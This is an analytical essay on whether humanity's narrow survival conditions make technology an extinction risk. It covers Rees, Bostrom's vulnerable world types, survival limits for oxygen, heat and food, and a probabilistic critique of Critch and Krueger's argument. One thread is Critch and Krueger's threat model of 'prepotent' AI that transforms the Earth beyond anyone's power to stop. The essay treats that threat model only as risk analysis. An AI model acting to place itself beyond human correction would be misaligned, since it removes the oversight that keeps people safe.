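# The fragility of human life as an argument for extinction risk from technology

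## What the argument claims

People can survive only with enough oxygen, drinkable water, digestible food, and levels of heat and radiation their bodies can bear. Most also depend on farms, power stations and trade routes that strangers run. The fragility argument is that, because survival requires such specific conditions, a technology able to change them worldwide could kill everyone, even if nobody who built or used it wanted anyone to die.

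Writers on catastrophic risk have raised this worry about particle colliders, pollution, engineered microbes and artificial intelligence. The AI researchers Critch and Krueger (2020) named one version of it the "Human Fragility Argument" in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, but the worry is older. It contains several separate claims, and different kinds of evidence bear on each, though it can sound obvious when stated briefly.

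### The four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. People survive only where certain physical, chemical and biological conditions hold (call these the survival conditions).
2. Some technology can move at least one survival condition, across the whole world, past the point at which people die.
3. Nobody foresees the harm and prevents it, or notices it and stops it, in time.
4. No group of people comes through alive and able to recover.

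If all four are true of a technology that people build and use, humanity dies out. If any one is false, the argument fails for that technology. Step 3 would be false if an industrial gas slowly ruined the air, but chemists detected the damage within ten years and governments banned the gas. Step 4 would be false if nobody banned it and billions died, but several thousand people survived on a remote island with seed, tools and enough children. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on the subject, gives much the same conditions. A catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across the wide range of environments that people inhabit, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and overcome the human ability to learn about the threat and respond.

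Hardly anyone would dispute step 1, but it supports very little on its own. We can't infer from people's need for oxygen whether anything they might build could remove it. Steps 2 to 4 are claims about particular technologies and societies, so they need a new argument in each case.

The argument needs less support to show that some technology *could* end the species than to show that extinction is *likely*. The weaker conclusion requires only that steps 2 to 4 might all come true together, and almost nothing rules that out for inventions that nobody has made yet. That conclusion is therefore fairly safe, but it gives no guide to how worried anyone should be. The stronger conclusion requires a probability for each step given the steps before it, and these probabilities are multiplied. To illustrate the arithmetic, an even chance for each of steps 2, 3 and 4 gives one in eight. Estimating each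 step in isolation would be a mistake, because a change that is fast and reaches everywhere leaves people both little time to respond and few places to hide. A technology that easily meets step 3 may well meet step 4 more easily too.

### What it is that is fragile

The word "fragile" can describe a human body, the systems that keep billions of people fed and supplied, or the human species, and people can easily switch between these meanings without noticing.

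Human bodies are clearly fragile, and the systems that supply them may be too. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the cosmologist Martin Rees's view that global supply chains are weak and that a catastrophe disrupting power and food would quickly make cities uninhabitable. But the fragility of individual bodies does not show that the species is fragile. The human species consists of many people in many places, with different climates, diets and livelihoods, and it ends only if they all die or the last few cannot reproduce.

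The epidemics that followed the European arrival in the Americas show that a population can lose most of its members and its institutions without dying out. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate that diseases carried by the colonists killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. The victims' bodies had no defence against these diseases, and whole civilizations collapsed. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Bostrom counts the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible among the things that destroyed those civilizations. Yet the survivors' descendants live in the Americas today. The example is limited, since a disease spares some of the people it reaches and a change to the whole atmosphere might not.

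The fragility of bodies therefore supports step 1. The fragility of supply systems makes step 2 more worrying, because a disturbance too mild to kill anyone directly can still starve people by disrupting the systems that feed them. David Manheim bases his "fragile world hypothesis" on the idea that complexity is itself a source of danger. Neither kind of fragility is enough to establish step 4. After surveying how disasters might combine and worsen each other, ÓhÉigeartaigh still judges total extinction "a very high bar".

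### Accident, malice and war

In this argument, accidental harm means harm that nobody who builds or runs a technology intends. It includes sudden mishaps, such as explosions, and the side effects of a system that is working as its owners wanted, such as air pollution from a steel mill.

The fragility argument is meant to hold where no one is trying to destroy anything, so malice and war are separate cases. An example of malice is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and wanted to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. In war the parties mean to kill, though ordinarily not to kill everybody, and a war that ended the species would go far beyond what any side had planned. Even if one calls that extinction unintended, the weapons would have done what their makers built them to do. A borderline case is a laboratory that breeds a pathogen as a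 weapon and then lets it escape by mistake, since the lethality is deliberate but the release is accidental.

Malice and accidents call for different evidence. The danger from malice depends on how many people want mass death and can get the means to cause it, and such people are rare. But anyone could cause an accident, because everyone makes mistakes or sometimes does not know what they are dealing with.

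### Catastrophe, collapse and extinction

Human extinction means the death of every human being. This definition leaves some room for dispute, such as whether digital copies of human minds would count as survivors, a question Critch and Krueger set aside. They write about extinction rather than catastrophes more broadly because it is definite enough for most purposes and because nearly everyone agrees that it matters.

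A global catastrophe is serious harm to people across the world, whether or not anyone survives. Authors set very different thresholds for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes one proposal of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation, an organization concerned with such risks, uses a tenth of the world's population. Ten million people are now roughly one in eight hundred, so a disaster could pass the first threshold and leave almost everyone alive.

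Lasting collapse, in which people survive but never rebuild, lies between catastrophe and extinction. Many authors write about "existential risk", a term that covers both extinction and lasting collapse. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity, and a permanent collapse would qualify even if people survived. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century therefore covers more than extinction. His figure for extinction alone could be no higher, and might be much lower.

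### From Rees to the Human Fragility Argument

Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, set out his warnings in a 2003 book, published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. Much of its prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces, concerns terrorists and embittered loners. But Rees adds that catastrophes could arise, "even more worryingly", from "technical misadventure", such as the unintended release of a fast-spreading pathogen or a devastating software error. He says such accidents are possible even in well-regulated institutions. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, Rees (2003) also imagines a world in which millions of people each have a finger on the button of a doomsday machine, so that one person's error "could do us all in". But he immediately adds that this situation might be too unstable ever to arise, like a very tall house of cards.

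Rees put the odds that "our present civilisation on Earth" will last to the end of the century at no better than fifty-fifty. The Independent's review of the book, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the figure "pretty much guesswork", which seems fair. The figure is also only for civilisation. The prologue mentions a risk to humanity itself only as something further off, and gives no probability for it. Rees contributes mostly to steps 2 and 3, by listing things that might go wrong on a large scale without anyone intending it.

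Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. The balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it", and people cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is, roughly, that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing grave crimes, no reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilization even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom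 leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

He then sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage happens. In type 1, destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it. His example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In type 2a, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so, as when a nuclear power could strike first and escape retaliation. Type 0 and type 2b matter more for an argument about accidents.

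A type-0 vulnerability exists where a technology "carries a hidden risk" and "the default outcome when it is discovered is inadvertent civilizational devastation". Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly starts converting ordinary matter into a different form and destroys the planet, which he considers very improbable. He describes type 0 as a limiting case in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed is zero. Responsible people go ahead with the technology after an ordinary amount of scrutiny and turn out to be wrong. Unlike his definitions of types 1, 2a and 2b, his definition of type 0 does not refer to the semi-anarchic default condition. That seems right, because police and treaties can restrain people only from doing what somebody knows to be dangerous, and in a type-0 case nobody knows of the danger in advance.

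"Inadvertent" here has the narrow meaning that the disaster comes from bad luck and not from a failure to coordinate. Bostrom imagines that the scientists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and had known that ten more years of study would settle the question. They might have tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would get one first. This version fits type 2a, because rivalry would have pushed people into a gamble that they would all have preferred to postpone. If the air had then caught fire, most of us would still call it an accident, since nobody would have sought that result. So the fragility argument covers more cases than type 0 does, and one cannot test it by looking for type-0 cases alone.

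It also covers type 2b, in which "a great many actors face incentives to take some slightly damaging action" and the combined effect is devastation. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, so that emissions cause 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of the expected figure of about 3. No single driver or power company could cause the devastation, and none intends it. Step 3 works differently here than in a type-0 case, where people fail to see the harm coming. In type 2b they may see it clearly but fail to stop it, because each of them gains by carrying on.

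The devastation in Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis can fall far short of extinction. He defines it as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. Today it would mean about 1.2 billion deaths and leave some seven billion people alive. The economic criterion does not strictly require any deaths. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe, but sets it aside because a lesser disaster would already be bad enough to justify drastic measures against it. Anyone who cites the hypothesis as an argument for extinction risk therefore needs separate support for step 4.

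Critch and Krueger address extinction directly. They define prepotent AI as AI whose deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. This definition includes the worldwide reach that step 2 requires and half of step 3, because nobody can halt the change once it has begun. It leaves open whether the change would be fatal, but they claim that "most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable to humanity". From this they infer that a prepotent system would probably kill everyone if its makers made no effort to make it safe. This claim about likelihood is much stronger than Rees's warning that accidents may happen. Critch and Krueger do not say how much effort would be enough. They write that without a rigorous theory of what keeps humanity safe, it is hard to tell how much risk any particular system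 carries, or how much of that risk further work would remove.

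## The conditions human beings need to survive

Critch and Krueger call the conditions people need to survive highly specific compared with those machines can tolerate, since machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. How easily something could make people's surroundings unlivable depends on how far these conditions would have to change before people died. Critch and Krueger do not give those limits. The table gives approximate figures for healthy adults.

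| Condition | Value today | Value at which healthy people die | What shelter or equipment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 20.9% of the air; a pressure of 21.2 kilopascals (kPa) at sea level | 6 to 8% kills within minutes; about 11 kPa is the lowest level at which people have settled | Bottled oxygen, sealed cabins, gradual adjustment to altitude |
| Carbon dioxide | About 0.04% of the air | Around 10%, within minutes | Ventilation; chemical scrubbers in sealed spaces |
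| Heat and humidity | Highest wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C | For young adults at rest for six hours, about 34 °C wet-bulb in humid air and 26 °C in very dry air | Shade, water, fans, air conditioning |
| Fresh water | Rain and snow renew the supply; an adult drinks 2 to 3 litres a day | About three days without any, less in heat | Wells, tanks, desalination |
| Ultraviolet radiation | The ozone layer absorbs most of the harmful part | No sharp threshold; burns, eye damage and cancers increase | Clothing, roofs, glass |
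| Other radiation, from radioactive material and space | 2 to 3 millisieverts a year from natural sources | A sudden dose of 4 to 5 sieverts kills about half of untreated people | Thick layers of earth or concrete |
| Food | About 3 billion tonnes of cereals a year; an adult needs some 2,100 kilocalories a day | About two months without any | Stores, greenhouses, imports |

The figures for carbon dioxide, water, radiation and starvation are rounded medical rules of thumb, and they vary with age, body size and treatment. A loss of ozone would expose people to more ultraviolet light, but the damage to their crops might threaten them more than the damage to their skin.

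### Oxygen over minutes and over generations

Ordinary air is 20.9 per cent oxygen, equivalent to an oxygen pressure of 21.2 kPa at sea level, according to Berkeley Lab's *Oxygen deficiency hazards and asphyxiation*. OSHA's *Oxygen Concentration Effects* (2018), a training sheet on confined spaces, lists eight minutes of exposure to 6 to 8 per cent oxygen as fatal. At 4 to 6 per cent, a person falls into a coma in less than 40 seconds, according to a US Chemical Safety Board bulletin on nitrogen accidents.

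These percentages apply at sea level. Lungs respond to the pressure of the oxygen, which depends on the total air pressure as well as the percentage. *High-altitude medicine* gives the air pressure on the summit of Everest as 253 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), a third of the sea-level value. A climber there gets as little oxygen as a worker at sea level in a tank containing 7 per cent oxygen. The worker would die within minutes, but a few climbers have reached the summit without bottled oxygen after weeks of getting used to the altitude. The lethal level therefore depends partly on how quickly the oxygen falls.

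It is also much easier to survive somewhere for an afternoon than to raise children there. *The human physiological impact of global deoxygenation* uses the highest recorded permanent settlement as the limit for long-term survival. This was Quilcha, a now-abandoned Chilean mining village at 5,340 metres, where the oxygen pressure was 11.3 kPa, slightly more than half the sea-level value. The highest settlement today is La Rinconada in Peru, at 5,100 metres, with around 30,000 inhabitants. Women have given birth there, but nobody knows whether the birth rate could sustain the town's population.

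The town's residents are not a fair sample of humanity either. Those described in *Excessive Erythrocytosis and Chronic Mountain Sickness in Dwellers of the Highest City* are mostly gold miners and their relatives, fairly young, who came from places already above 3,800 metres and had lived in the town for only a few years. Even so, *Performance in the Six-Minute Walking Test Does Not Discriminate Excessive Erythrocytosis Patients* reports that 44.1 per cent of residents have an excess of red blood cells and 13.9 per cent have chronic mountain sickness. A safer benchmark is the 14.4 million people who live at 3,500 metres or higher, according to *Global and country-level estimates of human population at high altitude*. Air pressure at that height is about two-thirds of that at sea level. Human populations can therefore live with about a third less oxygen than most people now have, but it is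 doubtful that they could live with half as much.

### Wet-bulb temperature and the 35 °C limit

A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat and has to get rid of all of it. When the air is cooler than the skin, some heat escapes directly. In hotter air the body relies on sweat, which cools it only by evaporating, and humid air slows evaporation. Wet-bulb temperature combines heat and humidity in one number. It is the reading on a thermometer with a wet cloth around its bulb and a strong current of air blowing over it. Evaporation cools the bulb, so the reading is lower than the air temperature unless the air is saturated with water.

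Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used wet-bulb temperature to derive a physical limit on the heat people can survive. The body's core stays near 37 °C, and the skin is normally at 35 °C or below, because heat can flow outward only if the skin is cooler than the core. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet it is or however strong the wind. Above a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C, the skin must therefore warm, and the core warms with it. Core temperatures reach the lethal range of 42 to 43 °C when the skin is at 37 to 38 °C.

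People can store heat for a few hours if they have time to recover afterwards, but humid heatwaves allow little recovery because the lowest wet-bulb temperature at night is typically within 2 or 3 °C of the daytime peak. Sherwood and Huber therefore put the survivable limit for a six-hour peak close to 35 °C, though they said it might be off by a degree or two. The limit assumes a person who is naked, resting in the shade, drenched with water and exposed to a gale. They chose a measure that no change of clothing or behaviour could overcome, so real people should be in danger at lower temperatures.

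The highest wet-bulb temperatures in Sherwood and Huber's data, which covered 1999 to 2008, were about 30 °C, with a tiny fraction reaching 31 °C. This leaves a margin of about 4 °C below the 35 °C limit. The most common yearly maximum was 26 to 27 °C. Peak values are similar around the world because the hottest deserts are dry, and hot, moist air tends to rise and form storms that cool the ground. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* cites later work by Raymond and colleagues, who found short episodes near 35 °C, and in some places briefly above it, in South Asia and the Persian Gulf. These episodes were shorter than the sustained exposure in Sherwood and Huber's argument, but they show that wet-bulb temperatures can exceed the maximum in the 1999 to 2008 data.

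In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, peak wet-bulb temperature rises by 0.75 °C for each degree of global warming, because the tropics warm more slowly than the rest of the planet. They conclude that small zones would pass the limit at about 7 °C of warming, and that at 11 to 12 °C these zones would cover most of the places where people now live. They cite an estimate that burning all available fossil fuels could cause 2.75 doublings of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2300. At the low end of the range they use, 1.9 °C per doubling, the planet would warm by about 5 °C and no place would pass the limit. At the high end, 4.5 °C per doubling, it would warm by about 12 °C. Warming of 10 °C would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but by their estimate slightly more than half of the land that is now habitable would remain so.

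### What happened in the heat chambers

For a decade the limit of 35 °C rested on theory. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues then tested it at Pennsylvania State University in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2021). The subjects, described in the companion paper *Critical environmental limits for young, healthy adults (PSU HEAT Project)*, were 12 men and 13 women aged 18 to 34. They swallowed a capsule that transmitted their core temperature, then pedalled very gently in T-shirts and shorts to imitate the effort of everyday chores. After giving them half an hour to adjust, the researchers raised either the humidity or the air temperature in small steps every five minutes until the subject's core temperature, which had been steady, began to climb.

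This happened at average wet-bulb temperatures between 30.3 and 31.0 °C when the air was kept at 36, 38 or 40 °C and the humidity rose. It happened between 25.8 and 27.8 °C when the air was drier and the temperature rose. In every subject, it happened below 35 °C. The subjects' skin was hotter than the 35 °C that Sherwood and Huber assumed. In the dry trials, the hot air heated their skin even faster, but they sweated no more than in the humid trials. Vecellio and colleagues concluded that no single wet-bulb temperature can serve as the limit in all climates.

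The difference between these results and 35 °C is less alarming than it looks, even though parts of the world already have days at 30 or 31 °C. The experiment measured the point at which the body stops keeping its heat in balance, and a person can stay past that point for hours without dying. The subjects also wore clothes, moved about and had little moving air to cool them. *Why not 35 C*, an explanation of the results, adds that they were not acclimatized to heat.

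In *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) used rising humidity to find the turning point in 12 volunteers, then tested them above and below it. The turning point averaged about 32.3 °C wet-bulb. Each volunteer spent up to nine hours in a chamber at about 33.7 °C and, on another occasion, up to nine hours at about 30.9 °C. At the higher level, core temperature rose continuously, and the researchers projected that it would reach 40.2 °C, a level associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. At the lower level, it rose so slowly that heat stroke would take more than a day. Meade and colleagues took this as support for the stepwise method.

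Wang, Xu and colleagues disagree in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits*. They argue that the body takes hours to settle at a new temperature, so raising the humidity every five minutes makes body temperature start climbing too early. They tested 26 young adults in air at 42 °C on two schedules, one with half an hour of adjustment and steps every five minutes, and the other with four hours of adjustment and steps every hour. The fast schedule gave limits about 3.5 °C lower. When other volunteers spent long periods in fixed conditions, the results closely matched those from the slow schedule.

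*Validity and reliability of a protocol to establish human critical environmental limits* reports almost perfect agreement when 11 subjects repeated the Penn State method on another day. This repeatability does not answer the objection from Wang and colleagues, because a second test with the same quick steps would repeat the same error. The long exposures by Meade and colleagues are better evidence, but the results conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, perhaps partly because the volunteers differed.

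In *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat*, Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues (2023) modelled when heat kills, counting people as dead once their core temperature reached 43 °C, which is almost always fatal. For young adults resting in the shade for six hours, the survival limit was a wet-bulb temperature of 34.3 °C in saturated air, 33.6 °C at 50 per cent humidity and 25.8 °C at 10 per cent humidity, where the air temperature would be 53 °C. People over 65 sweat less, so their limits were lower, from 34.0 °C in saturated air to 21.9 °C at 10 per cent humidity.

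*How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) compares the limit for heat balance with the limit for survival. At 50 per cent humidity, a young adult doing very little can no longer lose heat as fast as they gain it at an air temperature of 39.5 °C, and one sitting still would die within three to six hours at 43.3 °C. Not every model puts the survival limit below a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. Of the four compared in *HomoTherm*, one gave a limit of 35 °C, provided the person could sweat enough, and three gave limits above 37 °C. The model that gave 35 °C holds the skin at that temperature, whereas the *HomoTherm* model lets both skin and core warm up.

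Most of this evidence puts the lethal limit in humid air, for a healthy young person at rest, within about a degree of Sherwood and Huber's original figure. The much lower figures describe either a loss of heat balance or dry heat, for which wet-bulb temperature is a poor guide. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues for replacing single thresholds with a test of whether the evaporation a body requires exceeds what its immediate surroundings allow. This seems right for predicting deaths, since sun, wind, work and drinking water all affect whether a person survives, and it also explains why shade helps so much.

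Forecasts depend heavily on the threshold chosen. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* uses the lower chamber limits and finds brief exceedances in parts of the Middle East and the Indus valley at only 1.5 °C of warming, with a sharp rise in exposure at 3 °C. By Sherwood and Huber's limit, exceedances begin at 7 °C. Both calculations concern outdoor conditions, and *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* notes that a fixed threshold can overstate the danger where people use technology, such as air conditioning, to reduce their exposure to heat. Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning could save most of humanity, because billions of people could not afford it, it would not protect outdoor workers or most livestock, and any power failure would become life-threatening.

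### Margin, buffer and speed

The margin of a survival condition is how far it can change before people die. Its buffer is the size of the underlying stock, which determines how much disturbance it takes to change the condition that far. Oxygen in a sealed bedroom has the same margin as oxygen outdoors but almost no buffer. One sleeper could reduce it to a lethal level within days, while all of humanity could not breathe enough to do the same to the atmosphere in thousands of years.

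The atmosphere's stock is easy to work out. About 10 tonnes of air lie above each square metre of ground at sea level. Over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, with an allowance for mountains, this makes about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ kg of air. Oxygen is 23 per cent of that by mass, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kg. Suppose that people burned 5,000 gigatonnes of fossil carbon, a round figure for all the coal, oil and gas that might be worth extracting. Each carbon atom, of mass 12, combines with one oxygen molecule, of mass 32:

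5,000 Gt × 32/12 ≈ 13,300 Gt = 1.33 × 10¹⁶ kg of oxygen

1.33 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 per cent

The share of oxygen in the air would fall from 20.9 to about 20.7 per cent. Moving to a place 90 metres higher has the same effect on oxygen pressure. The hydrogen in the fuel would also use up some oxygen, but even if all the fuel were natural gas, which contains the most hydrogen, the loss would only double. Lowering the oxygen pressure of the whole world to that of Quilcha would require burning more than forty times as much carbon, which would take about 20,000 years at the present rate of roughly 10 gigatonnes a year.

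The air holds so little carbon dioxide that people can easily change its level, and they have already raised it by half. A lethal concentration is more than two hundred times the present one. If people burned all available fossil fuel and carbon dioxide doubled 2.75 times from its pre-industrial level of 0.028 per cent, it would reach about 0.19 per cent, still far from lethal. But carbon dioxide also raises the temperature, where the margin for survival is a few degrees. Burning all that fuel would use up 1 per cent of the oxygen and leave the air breathable, yet on the high estimate it could make much of the land too hot to live on. Waste heat from machines, in large enough amounts, would reduce the same temperature margin.

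The world's food reserves are small. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) expects record cereal stocks of 979.9 million tonnes at the close of the 2026/27 seasons and use of 2,974 million tonnes over those seasons, according to *Küresel gıda fiyatları Kasım'da üst üste ikinci ay geriledi*, an article in the Turkish business magazine Capital. At that rate of use, the stocks would last about four months. An earlier FAO forecast, reported in WAM's *Global cereal stocks forecast to rise by 17.2 million tonnes in 2027* (2026), put stocks at 32.4 per cent of a year's use, which is also about four months.

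The stocks could feed people for somewhat longer than four months, because a large part of the grain normally goes to animals and industry. Shared equally among 8.2 billion people, they come to about 120 kg each, which at roughly 3,500 kilocalories per kilogram is enough for 200 days. But nobody would share them equally, and some of the grain is in the wrong place. WAM attributes much of the expected increase in stocks to wheat piling up in Russia and Ukraine, where export disruptions are keeping it from buyers. The stocks could make up for a harvest one-third below normal for a single year, but if every harvest failed, they would run out well before the end of the year.

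Whether margins and buffers give people enough time to respond depends on how fast conditions change. Four months of grain stocks are adequate against a bad season in one region, because farmers elsewhere will harvest again soon, but not against anything that darkens the sky for two years. Ten degrees of warming over three centuries, the period Sherwood and Huber consider, would leave time for whole populations to move and for farmers to change what they grow, but the same warming over ten years would not. Speed matters for the body too, as the climbers on Everest show. A long list of narrow requirements is therefore little help in judging a technology's danger without an estimate of how much the technology could change conditions, and how fast.

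### People in the Arctic, in deserts and in orbit

One objection is that the conditions cannot be so narrow, because people already live in places that seem to violate them. Families live through Arctic winters at 40 degrees below zero, cities thrive in deserts, and crews spend months in orbit with a vacuum outside.

People in these places still have the conditions that human bodies need everywhere. A parka holds a layer of warm air against the skin, and space stations and submarines hold breathable air. The National Academies report data from nine nuclear-powered submarines in which the oxygen pressure averaged 148 mmHg, a little below the 159 mmHg of sea-level air. The objection is right that people have become very good at taking these conditions with them. How much this helps in a global catastrophe depends on who makes the equipment and grows the food.

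Some of these communities supplied themselves. For many centuries Inuit and their ancestors lived on seals, whales, fish and caribou, and made their clothes, boats, lamps and houses from skin, bone, stone and snow. San foragers found their food and water in the Kalahari. Camel herders in Arabia and the Sahara were nearly self-sufficient, though they usually traded with oasis farmers for dates and grain. These cases show that human beings can live in a wide range of climates without factories, and are evidence that the species is less fragile than a city.

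Most people who live in such places today depend on the rest of the world. Arctic towns get their fuel, machinery and much of their food by ship and aircraft, even where families still hunt. Large Gulf cities import most of their food and rely on desalinated seawater for drinking, which takes a constant supply of energy and spare parts to produce. The people of La Rinconada live too high to grow ordinary crops and support themselves by selling gold. The crew of the International Space Station recycle their water and make oxygen from it, but their meals and replacement parts arrive on cargo spacecraft, and without deliveries they would have to return to Earth within months.

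Life in orbit is therefore the most impressive of these examples but the weakest evidence that people could survive on their own. The self-sufficient Arctic and desert peoples are much better evidence that a refuge is possible, but their way of life fed only small numbers and required skills that took children many years to learn. It also depended on living animals and plants, so an Arctic family would starve if the seals disappeared.

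## Whether a large, undirected change to the Earth would probably be fatal

In their Human Fragility Argument, Critch and Krueger argue that if something altered the whole Earth with no regard for the limits of human survival, it would probably kill everyone. The limits alone do not establish this. Critch and Krueger credit the same conclusion to several earlier writers, including Bostrom.

### The Human Fragility Argument

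Critch and Krueger write about prepotent AI, but their reasoning depends little on the cause being AI and would apply equally to any other global change that people could not stop.

Critch and Krueger start from the claim that a large enough change in any one of the conditions for human survival would be fatal. An unstoppable global change might leave the Earth livable at first, but many kinds of change, "if compounded over time", would eventually push one of these conditions past its limit. They grant that each particular route to extinction is unlikely, but hold that the chance of *some* route is "much higher" because there are so many conditions to violate.

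Critch and Krueger expect an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system to leave the Earth unlivable, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be unlivable. They use this comparison to answer an objection they anticipate, that the conditions humans need cannot be hard to maintain because they have lasted as long as humanity has.

A planet picked at random would probably be fatal to humans. An unprotected person would die within minutes on any of the other seven planets in the solar system. The surface of Venus is hot enough to melt lead, the air pressure on Mars is less than a hundredth of the Earth's, and Jupiter has no solid surface. It is less clear that a changed Earth would resemble such a planet, or that many unlikely routes to extinction together make extinction likely.

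### Adding up the unlikely routes

Suppose people need ten conditions to survive, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still holding after some great change. If the conditions are independent, so that the failure of one makes the others no more or less likely to fail, the chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. On these numbers, Critch and Krueger are right that the change would probably be fatal, even though each single failure is improbable.

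If each condition has a 99 per cent chance of holding, however, the chance that all ten hold is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. At 90 per cent each, seven conditions are enough to make extinction more likely than not, but at 99 per cent it takes 69. The number of conditions therefore matters much less than the chance that each one will fail, for which Critch and Krueger give no figures.

The result also depends on whether the conditions fail together. If either all hold or all fail, the chance of survival is the same as the chance that any one condition holds, which is 90 per cent in the first case and 99 per cent in the second. If no two conditions could fail together, ten 10 per cent chances of failure would add up to certain extinction. Ten conditions that each have a 90 per cent chance of holding can therefore give any chance of survival from zero to 90 per cent.

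The conditions people need to survive are partly correlated. Smoke that blocks sunlight both cools the ground and ruins the harvest, so temperature and food are not independent risks. If the chance of each condition being met stays the same, this correlation makes survival more likely than in the calculation that assumes independence.

Some conditions also add almost nothing to the total risk. For most technologies, the risk from lost oxygen is close to zero because the air holds so much of it. Dividing "food" into protein, fat and vitamins makes the list of conditions longer but doesn't change the chance that people will starve. The fact that small risks add up is a good reason not to dismiss a technology merely because each way it might kill everyone looks improbable. But concluding that extinction is likely still requires an estimate for each condition and some idea of how the conditions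 are connected.

### What "most states" could mean

Critch and Krueger's other premise is that most potential future states of the Earth are unsurvivable. Counting states can't establish this. Temperature, pressure and the composition of the air vary continuously, so there are infinitely many survivable states and infinitely many fatal ones. Whether most states are fatal, and whether the Earth will probably end up in one of them, depends on the choice of probability measure, which is a rule that assigns each range of states a share of the total.

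The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a famous example in 1889. Draw a circle with an equilateral triangle inside it, its corners touching the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Three ways of drawing it give three answers:

- Pick both ends at random on the circle. Place one corner of the triangle at the first end, and the chord is longer if the second end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The chance is 1/3.
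- Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle. The chord is longer if the point is in the inner half of the radius, so the chance is 1/2.
- Pick the chord's midpoint at random anywhere inside the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies within a smaller circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4.

Each method is a reasonable reading of "at random", and the question has no answer until someone chooses between them.

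The share of conditions that would be fatal also depends on how the possibilities are weighted. Suppose that carbon dioxide could end up as anywhere from 0.01 to 100 per cent of the air, and that people die above 10 per cent (this ignores warming). If every percentage point is equally likely, about 90 per cent of the possible outcomes are fatal. One could instead treat every tenfold increase as equally likely, which is a natural choice because carbon dioxide's warming effect depends on how many times its concentration doubles. The range contains four tenfold increases, and people survive the first three, so only 25 per cent of outcomes are fatal. The claim that most states are fatal is therefore true only under the first weighting, even though both calculations use the same range and lethal limit.

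Critch and Krueger partly recognize the problem. They say the chance of extinction depends on the distribution from which the prepotent technology "would be drawn", and that this distribution depends on how much effort people put into safety. This is better than counting states of the Earth, because the people in laboratories and companies who make inventions reject most designs that would obviously poison them. But nobody knows the distribution, so Critch and Krueger cannot say how much risk a given system carries.

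Critch and Krueger cite two bodies of research that support opposite conclusions. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that disasters are to be expected in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part quickly affects the others. Studies of "highly reliable organizations" suggest instead that people can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. But decades are a short time here, because Critch and Krueger ask about safety over the indefinite future. A system with a one in a thousand chance of fatal failure each year would have a 95 per cent chance of surviving its first 50 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000.

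Critch also had a practical reason for leaving the probability open. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, he said he did not want to divide readers who might put the risk at 1 per cent from those who might put it at 30. That is reasonable in a research agenda, but it means the Human Fragility Argument uses the word "likely" without an estimate to support it.

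### Starting from an Earth that people can live on

The comparison with an arbitrary planet is also weak because a changed Earth starts with breathable air, oceans and a moderate temperature, and keeps them unless something removes them. A planet picked at random could have any mass, atmosphere or distance from its star. The comparison works only for a change so great that Earth's starting conditions no longer matter.

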